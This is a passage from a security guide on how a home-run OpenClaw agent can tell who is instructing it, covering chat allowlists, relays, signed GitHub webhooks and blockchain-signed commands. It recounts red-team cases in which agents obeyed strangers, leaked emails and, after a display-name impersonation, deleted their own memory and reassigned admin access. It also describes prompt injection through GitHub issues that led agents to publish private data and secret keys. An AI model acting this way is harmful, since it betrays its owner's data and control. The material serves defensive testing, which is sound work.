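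These checks apply to whoever triggers the agent, not to everyone whose text it reads. If a collaborator replies to a stranger's message and mentions the bot, the gateway checks only the collaborator, but by default it also passes the stranger's quoted message to the model. The `contextVisibility` setting can limit this extra text to approved senders, with an option to still include one quoted message.

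### Why a relay hides the author

Suppose one collaborator prefers Matrix, while the agent's bot is on Discord. The operator installs a relay, software that copies messages from one platform to the other. When the collaborator writes on Matrix, the relay posts the text on Discord from its own account. Discord correctly identifies that account to the gateway as the sender. The sender field doesn't contain the collaborator's Matrix identifier, although the relay may put the collaborator's name at the start of the text or use it as a display name.

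The agent therefore relies on the relay to identify the original author. The collaborator can use the agent only if the operator puts the relay on the allowlist, which also lets in everyone else whose messages the relay copies. Checking for the collaborator's name would bring back the Nextcloud flaw, since a stranger on Matrix could take the same name. Even if the relay copied the permanent Matrix identifier into the message, anyone who controlled the relay could forge it.

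Some relays create a separate account for each remote person. If the relay assigns these accounts correctly, the gateway can use their identifiers to tell people apart. But the relay controls all of the accounts, so its owner, or someone who breaks into it, can still write as any of them.

Connecting the gateway directly to each platform is usually better than using a relay, because the gateway then receives the collaborator's Matrix identifier from Matrix and their Discord identifier from Discord. OpenClaw's `session.identityLinks` setting lets the operator record that both belong to the same person, so the conversations can share a session. If the operator has to use a relay, the relay's account should have no more authority than the least trusted person who can write through it.

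### *Agents of Chaos*

The best experiment on these problems is in *Agents of Chaos* (2026). Shapira, Wendler and colleagues ran six OpenClaw agents in February 2026 and invited twenty AI researchers to spend two weeks trying to break them. Each agent had its own virtual machine. The agents had email accounts, unrestricted shell access and permission to edit their own instruction files, and they shared Discord servers with their owners and other people. Four agents used the model Kimi K2.5, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. The aim was to find examples of failure, so the study does not estimate how often each attack works.

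Case 2 tested whether the agents would obey people who did not own them, and they mostly did. They listed files, transferred data and ran other commands without the owner's involvement, even when the request had no clear purpose. In one exchange, a researcher complained about a lost email, said time was running out, and asked an agent for a table of all emails since the previous day. The agent returned 124 records, including senders and subjects. When he asked for the contents, it returned the text of nine emails unrelated to him. The agents generally refused only requests that looked openly suspicious, such as one for their configuration files.

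The agents had no enforced rule limiting what non-owners could request, so nobody needed a false identity for this, and correct account numbers would have made no difference.

In Case 8, a researcher impersonated the agent's owner by changing their Discord display name to "Chris", the owner's name. The researcher then made privileged requests in a channel where the agent had already refused them. The agent detected the change because the researcher's Discord user ID was still the same. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. There, the agent had none of the earlier conversation in its context, and it accepted the researcher as its owner. It deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings and character, changed its own name, and reassigned administrative access.

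Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent user ID in the agent's instructions. That should help, but the model would still have to compare the IDs correctly each time, and these agents could rewrite their own instructions. Having the gateway compare the IDs before the model reads anything would be more reliable. Separate sessions protect one person's conversation from another, but, as this case shows, a warning in one session does not reach the next, so the identity check has to happen outside the session.

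### Was it a fair test?

OpenClaw's maintainers objected that the researchers had tested a personal assistant as though it were a public, multi-user bot. Their statement is reported second-hand by OpenClaw Report, a website about the project, which quotes a maintainer named Vignesh calling the exercise "pretty disingenuous". According to the site, the maintainers also complained that the study didn't compare OpenClaw with similar products and that the researchers had created a vulnerability by connecting agents to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. OpenClaw's documentation supports their main objection, since it recommends one trust boundary per gateway.

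The researchers have largely conceded this. In the later web version of the study, they say their setup did not follow OpenClaw's security recommendations and is best considered a "homebrewed" system for multiple agents and users. The setup section of the February preprint by Shapira and colleagues lacks this caveat, so the maintainers had good reason to complain about that version.

Case 8 does not show that anyone on Discord can take over a normally configured OpenClaw agent. Under the default pairing policy, a stranger who sends a direct message under the owner's name receives a code, and the message never reaches the model.

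But it is much less reassuring about people the operator has already approved. Both of the example agent's collaborators are on the allowlist, so their messages reach the model. If one of them changed their display name to the operator's and opened a new chat, the agent could make the same mistake. Case 2 suggests that the collaborator might not even have to change the name. The maintainers could correctly reply that collaborators who don't fully trust each other should use separate gateways, but that would mean the example agent, with its two collaborators, is outside the design they support.

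The other two objections matter less here. Comparing OpenClaw with other products would show whether it is unusually weak, but one successful attack is enough to show that an attack is possible. Cases 2 and 8 took place through Discord, so the connection to Moltbook does not explain them.

### What a correct account number leaves unproved

Even a perfect allowlist only establishes that a message came from a certain account. It still accepts messages from a stolen account, or from a child who has borrowed an unlocked phone, since platforms often keep a device logged in for months. A second login factor makes account theft harder, but it doesn't help with the borrowed phone.

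The number also does not show who wrote the text, so anything a collaborator pastes or forwards needs its own trust level.

For payments or changes to the agent's settings, the operator could require confirmation at the computer running the agent. A thief with access only to the chat account could not then complete the action. A second message from the same account would not work as confirmation, because a thief could send that too.

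### A spoofing test

The operator can test most of this in an hour with a spare chat account. A copy of the agent without the wallet, repository token or private files is best for this, because a failed test gives the spare account real authority. The gateway's logs are better evidence than the agent's replies, since the model may run and then produce a refusal. In steps 2 to 5, a pass means the model never runs.

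1. **Check the allowlists.** Every entry for a person should be a permanent account identifier, and every entry for a group should be a permanent group identifier. OpenClaw's command `openclaw security audit` warns about name-based entries on Telegram and Discord, but the operator should also read the lists.
2. **Write as a stranger.** Send a direct message from the spare account. Under the pairing policy, the bot should return a code and do nothing else. Under the allowlist policy, it should ignore the message. Do not approve the request.
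3. **Copy the operator's name.** Change the spare account's display name to the operator's and write again. Then restart the gateway and send another message. The restart is essential because the June flaws involved looking up names at startup. The bot may stay silent this time, as it doesn't repeat pairing codes.
4. **Try a handle.** On Telegram, add the spare account's handle to the allowlist, but not its number. A version with the fix should still refuse the sender. Remove the handle afterwards.
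5. **Try the group.** Add the spare account to a group that the agent accepts, but not to the list of permitted senders. Mention the bot, reply to one of its messages, and press any buttons it has posted. The buttons are worth testing because GitLab's *OpenClaw* (2026) describes a flaw that let Telegram button presses skip a sender check. AISLE, a security company that has reported many OpenClaw flaws, also lists a Twitch allowlist that the software did not enforce at all.
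6. **Become a collaborator.** Make sure that the agent already has a command owner, because OpenClaw may otherwise give that role to the first sender whom the operator approves. Then approve the spare account and restore its original display name. Ask the agent to create an empty file, which a collaborator should not be able to do. If it refuses, change the name to the operator's, open a new private chat and ask again.
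7. **Test any relay.** Copy the operator's name on the remote platform and make the same request through the relay.

The two halves of step 6 test for different problems. If the agent creates the file when the spare account asks under its own name, it is giving collaborators too much authority, and better identification won't fix that. If it creates the file only after the name change, the model is using the display name to decide who the operator is, as in case 8. A refusal in both halves is encouraging but is weaker evidence than a pass in the earlier steps, because the model might respond differently to another request. After the test, the operator should remove the spare account from every allowlist and from the stored pairing approvals.

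## What does a signed repository webhook prove?

The example agent receives webhooks at an address that the operator has registered with the code-hosting service. Anyone who finds the address can also send requests to it, so the gateway needs a way to recognise genuine webhooks. In this example, the repository is on GitHub, which signs its webhooks for this purpose.

### How the gateway checks a signature

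GitHub's *Validating webhook deliveries* describes the procedure:

1. The operator generates a long random secret, enters it in the webhook's settings on GitHub, and stores a copy where the gateway can read it.
2. When an event occurs, GitHub writes a structured description of it, which becomes the body of the request. GitHub then combines the body with the secret, using a function called HMAC-SHA256, and puts the result in the `X-Hub-Signature-256` header.
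3. The gateway does the same calculation on the body it received.
4. The gateway compares the two results, and rejects the request if they differ or if the header is missing.

SHA-256 is a hash function, which turns any input into a 256-bit number in a way that nobody knows how to reverse. HMAC applies it twice:

HMAC(K, m) = H((K ⊕ opad) ‖ H((K ⊕ ipad) ‖ m))

Here H is SHA-256, K is the secret padded to 64 bytes, and m is the body. The symbol ⊕ is bitwise XOR, ‖ joins strings end to end, and ipad and opad are fixed patterns. Hashing the secret and the body together only once would be unsafe. SHA-256 works through its input in blocks, so an attacker with one such hash could continue the calculation and produce a valid hash for a longer message without knowing the secret. The outer hash prevents this.

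The gateway has to check the signature against the exact bytes of the body. If it parses the body and writes it out again, the spacing may change, and genuine events will then fail the check.

GitHub also warns against comparing signatures with an ordinary equality test, which may stop at the first wrong character and so take slightly longer when the start of a guess is correct. A signature has 64 hexadecimal digits, so an attacker who could measure the delay perfectly could find them one at a time, in at most 16 × 64 = 1,024 guesses instead of up to 16^64. Network noise makes this much harder, but a constant-time comparison removes the problem with almost no extra work.

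Strictly speaking, an HMAC is not a digital signature, because both sides hold the same secret. An attacker who persuades the agent to read the secret from the disk can forge events from then on. The operator should store the secret where the agent's shell can't reach it.

### Replay

According to GitHub's *Webhook events and payloads*, GitHub computes the signature from the request body. The delivery identifier, event name and webhook number are in headers, so the signature doesn't cover them. None of the headers GitHub lists contains a timestamp. The body includes times, such as when somebody created an issue, but these don't show when GitHub sent the request.

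An attacker who obtains one genuine delivery can therefore send it again a month later, and the signature will still be valid. GitHub's *Best practices for using webhooks* suggests using the `X-GitHub-Delivery` header to make sure each delivery is unique. This catches accidental duplicates and exact copies, but an attacker can resend the delivery with a made-up identifier.

OpenClaw's developers made this mistake in an optional plugin for phone calls. GitLab's *GHSA-gcj7-r3hg-m7w6* (2026) explains that the plugin used an unsigned header to recognise repeated requests from Twilio, a phone service. The flaw was rated low in severity, and Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25458* (2026) notes that the attacker first needed one valid signed request. But the same plugin had several other replay flaws:

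- It gave Twilio events a new random identifier each time it parsed them, so a repeat never matched the original, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-32053* (2026).
- For Plivo, another phone service, the signature covered the base web address and a one-time value. GitLab's *GHSA-cg6c-q2hx-69h7* (2026) records that the plugin also included the unsigned end of the address when checking for repeats, so changing that part made an old request look new.
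- For a third service, Telnyx, it treated the same signature in a different encoding as a new request, as OSV's *CVE-2026-41351* (2026) describes.

A gateway for GitHub could easily have the same flaw. GitHub's JavaScript example converts the signature's digits to bytes before checking them, so it accepts the same signature in capital letters. A gateway that detected repeats by comparing header text would treat the capitalised copy as new.

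It is safer for the gateway to verify the signature and then store a hash of the body. Because the body has no signed sending time, the gateway has to keep each hash until the operator changes the secret, which makes the old signatures invalid. The hashes need little storage, about 12 megabytes a year for a thousand events a day at 32 bytes each. Signed blockchain commands also need protection against replay, though the details differ.

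Protection against replay can also block genuine events. If the home computer crashes after recording a hash but before doing the work, the gateway will reject GitHub's redelivery as a repeat. The gateway should therefore save the event to a queue and record the hash in a single step. The queue also lets the gateway respond within the 30 seconds GitHub expects, even though the agent may take much longer to finish.

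The event's name is also unsigned, so the gateway should check that the body matches it. For example, a request labelled as an issue should contain an issue.

### Getting a webhook to a home computer

A home router normally blocks connections that start outside. The operator can get around this in three ways.

With *polling*, the agent's machine requests new events from GitHub every few minutes. The machine doesn't have to accept outside connections, and the encrypted connection to GitHub replaces the signature check. Polling delays events, but this hardly matters for summaries of issues. Polling every five minutes takes 288 requests a day.

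With a *public port*, the operator sets the router to forward incoming requests to the gateway. Anyone on the internet can then reach the gateway, including people looking for flaws in the software that reads each request before checking its signature.

With a *tunnel*, a program on the home computer opens an outgoing connection to a company's server, which has a public address and passes requests back through that connection. Tunnels are popular for testing. Svix, a webhook software company, notes that GitHub's documentation covers a forwarding service called smee.io. A tunnel hides the home computer's address, but strangers can still send requests to the server's public address.

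If the encryption ends on the home computer, the tunnel company normally sees only the timing and size of requests. If it ends on the company's server, the company can read everything, and can also delay, drop or replay requests. It can't change a GitHub event without the secret. But it has the body and the matching signature, so it can test guesses at the secret on its own machines, and would soon find an easy one such as a pet's name. This is one reason GitHub advises using a random string.

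Polling seems best for the example agent. It removes the tunnel company from the list of potential attackers and delays events by only a few minutes.

### How OpenClaw's adapters skipped the check

Suwansathit and colleagues single out three adapters that failed to authenticate webhooks properly. In each case, OpenClaw had a way to check requests but didn't always use it.

Twilio's signature depends on the gateway's public address, but a gateway behind a tunnel receives requests at a local one, so genuine requests can fail the check. For people using the free version of ngrok, a tunnel service, the developers added a setting that skipped verification for requests from the computer's own address. But the tunnel program runs on that computer, so a stranger's request through the tunnel also appears to come from that address. OSV's *GHSA-c37p-4qqg-3p76* (2026) stresses that the plugin and the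 setting were both off by default. Since version 2026.2.14, the setting only helps the gateway work out its public address, and the signature must still match.

Working out that address is risky because a proxy usually supplies it in headers that a stranger can also write. Corgea's *OpenClaw optional voice-call plugin* describes such a flaw. The plugin now ignores those headers unless the operator has chosen to trust them.

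Telnyx signs requests with a private key, and the operator needs only the matching public key to check them. If the operator hadn't entered one, OpenClaw accepted unsigned requests, according to GCVE's *GHSA-4HG8-92X6-H2F3* (2026). OpenClaw now rejects them, although developers can still turn verification off for local testing.

The Telegram case was the most serious of the three for an agent that takes commands by chat. GCVE's *GHSA-MP5H-M6QJ-6292* (2026) explains that OpenClaw's webhook mode for Telegram, which is off by default, accepted requests without checking them if the operator hadn't set a secret. An attacker could put any account number in a forged message. OSV's *CVE-2026-28454* (2026) adds that this could get the message past the sender allowlist and run privileged commands. Permanent account identifiers were the right replacement for display names, but they don't help if an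 attacker can forge them. OpenClaw now refuses to start this mode without a secret.

Suwansathit and colleagues call the fixes "subtractive", meaning that the developers removed a way around the check without needing new cryptography. That describes the Twilio fix well, but in the other two cases the developers mainly added a requirement, because OpenClaw had treated a missing setting as permission to continue. An operator who writes a GitHub check should avoid both mistakes, particularly because GitHub omits the signature header when the webhook has no secret.

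Telegram's check is also weaker than GitHub's. Telegram sends the secret itself in a header and does not sign the body. The difference matters if a tunnel company can read the requests:

| What the tunnel company tries | GitHub webhook | Telegram webhook |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a message | Works | Works |
| Changing its text | Fails, because the signature no longer matches | Works |
| Inventing a message from the operator | Fails without the secret | Works after it has seen one request |
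| Replaying a message | Works unless the gateway remembers bodies | Works |
| Withholding a message | Works | Works |

OpenClaw's Telegram adapter doesn't need webhooks, so the example agent can avoid this risk by leaving that mode off.

### Who wrote each field?

A valid signature on a fresh event proves that GitHub sent it, but not that the issue's author is allowed to instruct the agent, because GitHub signs events for a stranger's issue in the same way as for the operator's.

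The body mixes facts that GitHub established with text that other people wrote. These are the fields that matter most in events about issues and pull requests (proposed changes to the code):

| Field | Who determines it | Safe use |
|---|---|---|
| `action`, such as "opened" | GitHub | Deciding whether to handle the event |
| `repository.id` and `issue.number` | GitHub | Finding the repository and the issue |
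| `sender.id` | GitHub | Identifying the account that triggered the event |
| `sender.login` | The account's holder, who can change it | Display only |
| `issue.user.id` | GitHub | Identifying who opened the issue |
| `author_association` | GitHub | A rough filter |
| Titles, descriptions and comments | Whoever wrote or last edited them | Reading as data |
| `pull_request.head.ref`, the branch's name | Whoever created the branch | Reading as data |
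| `pull_request.head.sha`, the commit's hash | Git, from contents that the contributor chose | Fixing the exact version of the code |
| Commit message, author's name and email | Whoever made the commit | Reading as data |

Even the fields that GitHub determines are easy to misread. The sender is the person who triggered the event, who may not have written the text. If a collaborator adds a label to a stranger's issue, GitHub sends an event with the collaborator as the sender and the stranger's full text in the body. A gateway that checked only the sender would give the stranger's text the collaborator's authority. GitHub also warns that it sometimes can't identify who triggered an event and fills in a placeholder account called "ghost". The gateway should give that account no authority.

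Checking who opened the issue is better but not enough, because people with sufficient access to a repository can edit other people's issues. If the agent obeyed any issue the operator opened, a collaborator with write access could add an instruction to one.

The `author_association` field describes the author's relationship to the repository, with values such as OWNER, COLLABORATOR, CONTRIBUTOR and NONE. A value other than NONE doesn't establish that the author can be trusted. CONTRIBUTOR, for example, only means that the project has previously accepted a commit from that person, which may have just corrected a spelling mistake. An allowlist of numeric account IDs is more precise.

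The commit's author field is even less reliable, since Git lets people enter any name and email address. Branch names can be dangerous even without a language model, because Git allows several characters that have special meanings in a shell. A script that pastes a branch name into a command may run part of the name as code.

The operator and both collaborators already have a chat bot, so the example agent doesn't need to accept instructions from the repository. An event could start one fixed task, such as summarising an issue, preferably in a process without access to the shell or the repository token.

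### Forks, edits and late commits

The collaborator in the first section asked the agent to run the tests on "the newest branch". On a public repository, anyone can make a copy, called a fork, change the code there, and open a pull request. If the agent treats the newest pull request as the newest branch, it will run a stranger's code on the operator's computer, even without prompt injection. GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, normally withholds secrets and write access from test runs for forks, but a home agent has no such rule unless the operator adds one. The gateway can recognise a pull request from a fork by comparing its source repository with its target repository.

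Text can change after someone has approved it. Suppose a collaborator reads an issue, finds it harmless, and asks the agent to work on it. If the issue's author edits it before the agent fetches it, the agent reads text that nobody has checked. Even without an edit, the collaborator may not have seen everything the agent reads, because GitHub hides HTML comments when it displays an issue but includes them in the underlying text. Approval should therefore apply to a saved copy of the full text, and the gateway can store its hash to detect changes.

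The same problem affects code. A pull request number and a branch name both point to the contributor's latest upload. If a collaborator approves pull request 40 and the contributor adds a commit a minute later, an agent told to "run the tests on 40" will run code the collaborator hasn't approved. The collaborator should approve a full commit hash, and the agent should test only that commit, although the collaborator may still have missed a problem in it.

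### Attacks through genuine issues

*GitHub MCP Exploited* (Invariant Labs, May 2025) showed how a GitHub issue could expose private data. Invariant Labs connected Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to a GitHub account through GitHub's MCP server, a connector that lets a model use the account. The account had a public repository and several private ones. They planted instructions in a public issue, then asked the agent to look at the open issues. The agent read the private repositories and published what it found in a public pull request, including the user's salary and plan to move to South America.

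The researchers used their own demonstration account, so nobody lost anything. By default, Claude Desktop asks users to confirm each tool call, though the researchers note that many choose "Always Allow". The demonstration was a single success on a model that is now more than a year old, so it shows that the attack was possible but not how often it would work today.

Invariant Labs stressed that the connector's code had no bug for GitHub to fix. *Exfil through an approved tool*, a page from a personal project, found no CVE number for the problem and no response from GitHub. Invariant Labs recommends letting an agent use only one repository per session. The example agent's token is already limited to one repository, but the agent could still copy a tax return from the operator's disk into a public comment there.

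Aikido Security, which sells code-scanning tools, found the same weakness in automated workflows. BeyondMachines' *PromptPwnd* (2025) reported the findings on 6 December. Daelman's *PromptPwnd* describes GitHub Actions workflows that put the text of issues, pull requests or commits directly into a model's prompt. One of these workflows, in the repository of Google's command-line agent Gemini CLI, used a model to sort new issues.

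Daelman tested the attack on a private copy with test credentials. An allowlist limited the model to four commands, which printed text or viewed, edited and commented on issues. Instructions in an issue still led the model to edit that issue and insert two secret keys, which anyone could have read if the repository had been public. Google fixed the workflow within four days of Aikido's report.

As their one precaution, the developers of this workflow had passed the issue's text through environment variables so that a shell would not run any of it as a command. This did not protect the model, which still read the same text.

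Daelman also found that, by default, the equivalent tools for Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex run only when the person who triggered them has write access. Operators can turn this restriction off, and Daelman says that doing so in Claude Code's tool would almost always let an attacker who could trigger the workflow obtain a privileged token. The restriction is worth copying, but like the sender checks in group chats, it doesn't cover everyone whose text the model reads.

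The attack on the coding assistant Cline began less than two months later and ended in a malicious release that reached real users in February 2026. In all three cases the harmful text was in a genuine issue rather than a forged event, so checking signatures would not have prevented any of them.

### Testing with forged, replayed and edited events

These tests need the same kind of stripped-down copy of the agent as the spoofing test. GitHub publishes a sample secret and message with the correct signature, which the operator can use to check the calculation first. The operator also needs a second GitHub account to act as the stranger. An operator who uses polling can skip the first five tests.

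| Test | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Send a request without a signature | The gateway rejects it |
| Remove the secret from the gateway's settings and restart | The gateway refuses to start the webhook, or rejects every request |
| Change one character of a genuine event's body and keep the signature | The gateway rejects it |
| Resend a genuine event unchanged, then with a new delivery identifier, then with the signature in capitals | The agent does not run again |
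| Turn the gateway off, open an issue, turn it on and ask GitHub to redeliver the event | The agent handles the issue once |
| As the stranger, open an issue asking the agent to create an empty file, then add a label to it from a collaborator's account | The agent creates no file |
| Approve the stranger's issue for the agent to work on, then edit it as the stranger | The gateway asks for approval again |
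| Approve a pull request from a fork for testing, then add a commit as the stranger | The agent tests the approved commit or nothing |

Deno, which makes software for running JavaScript, illustrates the third test with a sample server. The server accepts a signed body containing the word "opened", but rejects the same signature if somebody changes the word to "deleted".

Only the file test depends on the model's response, so it is worth repeating with different wording and after each change of model.

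## What does a blockchain message prove?

The example agent relies on a company to identify the sender of a chat message or webhook, but a blockchain has no such company. It is a shared record of transactions, which many computers (called nodes) store and extend in batches called blocks. The sender signs each transaction with a private key, and anyone can check which account the signature belongs to, so a stranger can't impersonate the account by changing a display name. But the signature is only evidence about the key, and the agent has to establish who is giving an instruction and whether they intend the agent to act now.

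Suppose the agent's wallet is on Base, a blockchain that posts its transactions to Ethereum, a larger one. Text could reach the agent there in several ways:

- *A memo.* Some blockchains let the sender attach a note to a payment, like the reference on a bank transfer.
- *Call data.* On Ethereum and Base, a transaction can include a string of bytes, which normally tells a contract (a program stored on the blockchain) what to do. A sender can put ordinary English there instead.
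- *A contract event.* A contract can write entries to a public log when it runs, and wallet software often reads these logs to find out about payments.

The sender's signature covers a memo or call data. An event is weaker evidence, because whoever wrote the contract decides what its log entries contain. A stranger's contract can log a message "from" the operator even if the operator has done nothing. The agent therefore has to check which contract produced an event and accept it only if the operator trusts that contract's code.

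Two other systems use similar keys without putting messages in transactions. XMTP is a messaging network that identifies people by their wallet addresses. A user signs once with the wallet to authorise a messaging app, and the app then uses its own keys for each message. A thief with the user's unlocked phone could therefore send messages even if the wallet's key is stored elsewhere. Nostr doesn't need a blockchain or a wallet. Users sign their posts and send them to servers, which store them and pass them on. The user sets the timestamp on each post, so it can show any date. A server can also deliver an old post again, and its signature will still be valid.

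### What a signature leaves open

A valid signature shows that somebody with the private key signed this exact data at some point, but that person may be a thief. *Bitcoin owners rocked by $116 million hack* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes thefts from users of Coldcard, a small device that keeps Bitcoin keys offline. A 2021 software update had made the devices generate predictable recovery phrases. Attackers could generate likely phrases on their own computers and try them until one opened a real wallet. By 3 August they had taken about 1,816 bitcoin from more than 5,200 addresses without touching a device, using signatures as valid as the owners'.

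If the example agent's operator keeps their signing key in a file on the same computer as the agent, an attacker who gets the agent to read that file can sign commands as the operator. The key should be on a separate device, such as a phone or hardware wallet. The agent needs only the operator's public address to check signatures.

A signature also doesn't show that the signer understood the data. Wallets used to display many messages as a long string of hexadecimal digits, which almost nobody can read. On Ethereum, a message and a transaction could even be encoded as the same bytes, so a user could sign a transaction believing it was a message. The developers fixed this by giving messages a prefix that no encoded transaction can start with.

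### A signed command

*EIP 712* (Bloemen, Logvinov and Evans) sets out a standard for signing data with named fields, which a wallet can show to the user before they sign. For example, an operator's command for the agent to pay a 20-dollar hosting bill needs six fields, including a nonce, which is a number the operator uses only once.

| Field | In this command | What an attacker could do if the signature didn't cover it |
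|---|---|---|
| Action | Pay | Take a request to check a bill's amount and address, and relabel it as a payment |
| Arguments | 20 dollars, to the hosting company's address | Change them to 500 dollars and the attacker's address |
| Agent identity | A number belonging to this agent | Send a copy to the operator's second agent, which pays the bill again |
| Chain | Base | Take a command that the operator tried on a test network, where coins are worthless, and submit it on Base |
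| Nonce | 17 | Submit the command 24 more times and empty the wallet |
| Expiry | 18:00 today | Hold the command back and release it months later, after the operator has paid by card |

The nonce doesn't stop the last attack if 17 is the latest number the operator has used, because the agent has never seen that number before.

Under EIP-712, the wallet signs this hash:

hash = keccak256(0x19 ‖ 0x01 ‖ domainSeparator ‖ hashStruct(message))

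keccak256 is Ethereum's usual hash function, and the first two bytes mark the data as a structured message. The last part is a hash of the command's field names, types and values. The domain separator is a hash of details that specify where the signature should be valid. Without it, a command signed for one application would be valid in any other that used the same fields.

The standard allows five details in the domain: a name, a version, a chain number, the address of the contract that will check the signature, and a "salt", which can be any distinguishing value. A program on the operator's computer checks the example command, so there is no contract address to enter. The operator can instead identify the agent by putting a random number in the salt. Changing that number cancels every old command, which is useful if a reinstallation erases the agent's record of used nonces.

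Bloemen and colleagues explicitly leave replay protection to each application. The usual solution is to include both a nonce and a deadline in the message. Ethernauta's *EIP-712* does this in its `Permit` message, which lets one account spend another's tokens.

The gateway should check the signature, the operator's address, the domain, the expiry and the nonce before the model reads anything. The simplest rule for nonces is to accept only a number higher than the last one. The gateway then has to store only one number, and the operator can cancel command 17 by sending command 18. As with webhooks, the gateway should save the command to a queue and record the nonce in a single step.

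An ordinary transaction from the operator's account to the agent's wallet already does much of this, because its signature normally covers the recipient, chain, call data and nonce. But it has no expiry, so a transaction with a low fee may stay pending for a long time. A separately signed command has an expiry, and it also works if it arrives through XMTP or Nostr, or in a transaction that someone else pays for.

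### How long should the agent wait?

The newest part of a blockchain can change. If two nodes publish competing blocks at about the same time, the network eventually keeps one and drops the other, which is called a reorganisation. According to Edgington, who coordinates work on making Ethereum's final confirmation faster, dropped transactions usually return to the queue and get into a later block. They may not return if an attacker caused the reorganisation to cancel a payment.

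*Finality* is the point after which a block should never change. Ethereum reaches it through two rounds of voting by validators, who have deposited money that they can lose for cheating. Each round lasts 32 slots of 12 seconds, so finality takes at least

2 × 32 × 12 = 768 seconds,

or nearly 13 minutes. A transaction at the start of a round has to wait for up to 32 more slots, which brings the maximum to about 19 minutes when the network is running normally. Edgington gives an average of 16 minutes. An attacker would need more than a third of the deposited money to finalise two conflicting histories, and would lose at least a third of all deposits, almost 13 million ether when Edgington wrote.

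The Ethereum Foundation's *Fast Confirmation Rule* describes a much earlier signal, after about 13 seconds. It is reliable only if messages between honest validators take less than 8 seconds and honest validators own at least 75% of the deposited money.

Base offers earlier confirmation because one operator's computer, the sequencer, decides the order of transactions. Base's *Transaction Finality* reports that fewer than 2 in 10 billion transactions have ever dropped out in a reorganisation. That low rate depends on the sequencer. Optimism, whose software Base was built on, acknowledges that a sequencer can technically remove a transaction until its data reaches Ethereum.

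| Blockchain | Early confirmation | Finality |
|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | About 13 seconds | 13 to 19 minutes |
| Base | About 0.2 seconds from the sequencer, 2 minutes for a record on Ethereum | About 20 minutes |
| Solana | None needed | About 150 milliseconds |
| Bitcoin | About 10 minutes for one block | No fixed point, though many people wait for six blocks |

The Solana figure dates from an upgrade on 21 October. Before that, finality took 12.8 seconds, according to The Block's *Anza's Alpenglow goes live on Solana, cutting finality to 150 milliseconds* (2026). Both numbers come from Anza, which developed the upgrade. Ethereum will probably take longer to improve. Edgington calls it a stretch goal to include the first step in an upgrade "likely sometime in 2027", and says that a lot of work remains. Even that date looks optimistic, because an upgrade two places ahead of it still had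 no date for the main network in late November, according to The Block's *Ethereum devs schedule Glamsterdam upgrade for Hoodi testnet on Dec. 15* (2026).

Bitcoin has no final vote, so confidence in a block grows as more blocks follow it. Short reorganisations still happen, and *Two block reorg at height 941880* (2026) records a recent one. Smaller networks have had much longer ones. FXStreet's *Monero suffers deepest-ever blockchain reorganization, invalidating 118 transactions* (2025) describes one that removed 18 blocks, or 36 minutes of history. The Block's *Litecoin rewrites three hours of history* (2026) reports that Litecoin lost 13 blocks in April 2026 after attackers exploited a bug. Before those blocks were removed, the attackers tried to spend the same coins twice through services that swap one currency for another.

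Decentralized Thoughts' *Finality Is in the Eye of the Behodler* (2025) argues that finality always depends on beliefs about the future. For the example agent, it also depends on what the agent is about to do. A reorganisation doesn't invalidate the operator's signature, so a signed command to run tests can start immediately. If the transaction reappears in a later block, the nonce prevents a second run. The agent should wait for finality when it relies on something that happened on the blockchain. For example, if it sends a customer a file in return for a payment, it can't take the file back when a reorganisation removes the payment.

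### The node can be wrong too

A home computer usually doesn't store the blockchain, so the agent queries a node or an indexer (a service that organises blockchain data for searching) and has to trust much of the answer. A dishonest service could hide a transaction or invent a payment, but it couldn't change the signed hosting command without invalidating the signature. This is another reason for the gateway to check signatures itself rather than accept a sender's address from the service.

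Honest services also make mistakes. Dune, which sells access to blockchain data, disclosed in May 2026 that it had missed a reorganisation on the Ink network (Dune, 2026). Its searches returned the dropped block instead of the one that replaced it.

Nodes label blocks as "latest", "safe" or "finalized", and these labels can be misleading. Under the fast confirmation rule, a "safe" block can be only 13 seconds old, according to the explanatory site *Fast Confirmation Rule*. An agent written when "safe" meant something stronger could start acting earlier without any change to its code. Arbitrum's *Finality and chain reorganizations* advises developers who depend on another blockchain to check that its nodes support both "safe" and "finalized", and to check what each label guarantees.

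Before acting on a large payment, the agent can ask two unrelated services for the finalised block and stop if they disagree. Running a node at home removes the need to trust a service, but it is a lot of work if only 500 dollars is at risk.

### Contract accounts and lost keys

Some accounts are contracts, with code that controls who can use them. The code might require two of three people to approve a payment. A contract has no private key, so the gateway can't work out the account's address from a signature. Instead, it checks the signature by calling `isValidSignature`, a standard contract function that Ethereum's *ERC-7739* builds on.

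Whether a contract accepts a signature can change over time. If the operator removes an old phone from the account, the contract can start rejecting that phone's signatures, even on commands that were valid yesterday. The gateway should therefore check the signature with the contract again just before acting, and it has to trust the node that returns the result.

One key can also control several contract accounts. Suppose the operator has one account that may request test runs and another that may order payments. A command signed for one could be valid for the other unless the signature specifies the account. ERC-7739 ties the signature to one account by hashing the message again with that account's details. *ERC-7803* proposes a different method because ERC-7739's approach is complicated and hard to apply when one contract account controls another.

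Contract accounts make it easier to recover from a lost key. The operator can replace the key and keep the same address if they set up a way to do this beforehand. An operator who loses the only copy of an ordinary account's key loses the account permanently and has to enter a new address in the gateway's settings.

An operator whose signing key is stolen should replace the registered address at the computer that runs the agent. If the gateway accepted a change of address signed with the old key, a thief who copied the key could change the address first and lock the operator out. Removing the old address also cancels any unused commands signed with its key. A stolen key for the agent's own wallet is more urgent, because the operator has to move the money before the thief does.

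### Anyone can write, and nobody can delete

Anyone can send a transaction to the agent's wallet without the operator's permission. The sender pays a fee, which discourages floods but doesn't prevent them. At one cent per transaction, an attacker could spend 10 dollars on a thousand transactions and run up a 100-dollar model bill, the same as with a thousand repository issues. The gateway can avoid this by discarding messages without a valid signature from the operator before they reach the model.

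Transactions are also public and permanent. Anyone can read the hosting command, see which company the operator pays, and perhaps send a convincing fake bill. Even an encrypted password is unsafe in a transaction, because an attacker can keep a copy and wait for the encryption key to leak. Permanence does help in one way, because nobody can edit the text after the operator approves it, as they could with a repository issue. But a hostile memo stays in the wallet's history, so the agent could read it a year later when the operator asks for a list of transactions for a tax return.

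Token names are a less obvious way for a stranger to get text to the model. Anyone can create a token, give it almost any name, and send some to the agent's wallet. If the operator then asks what the wallet contains, the model may read that name in the results.

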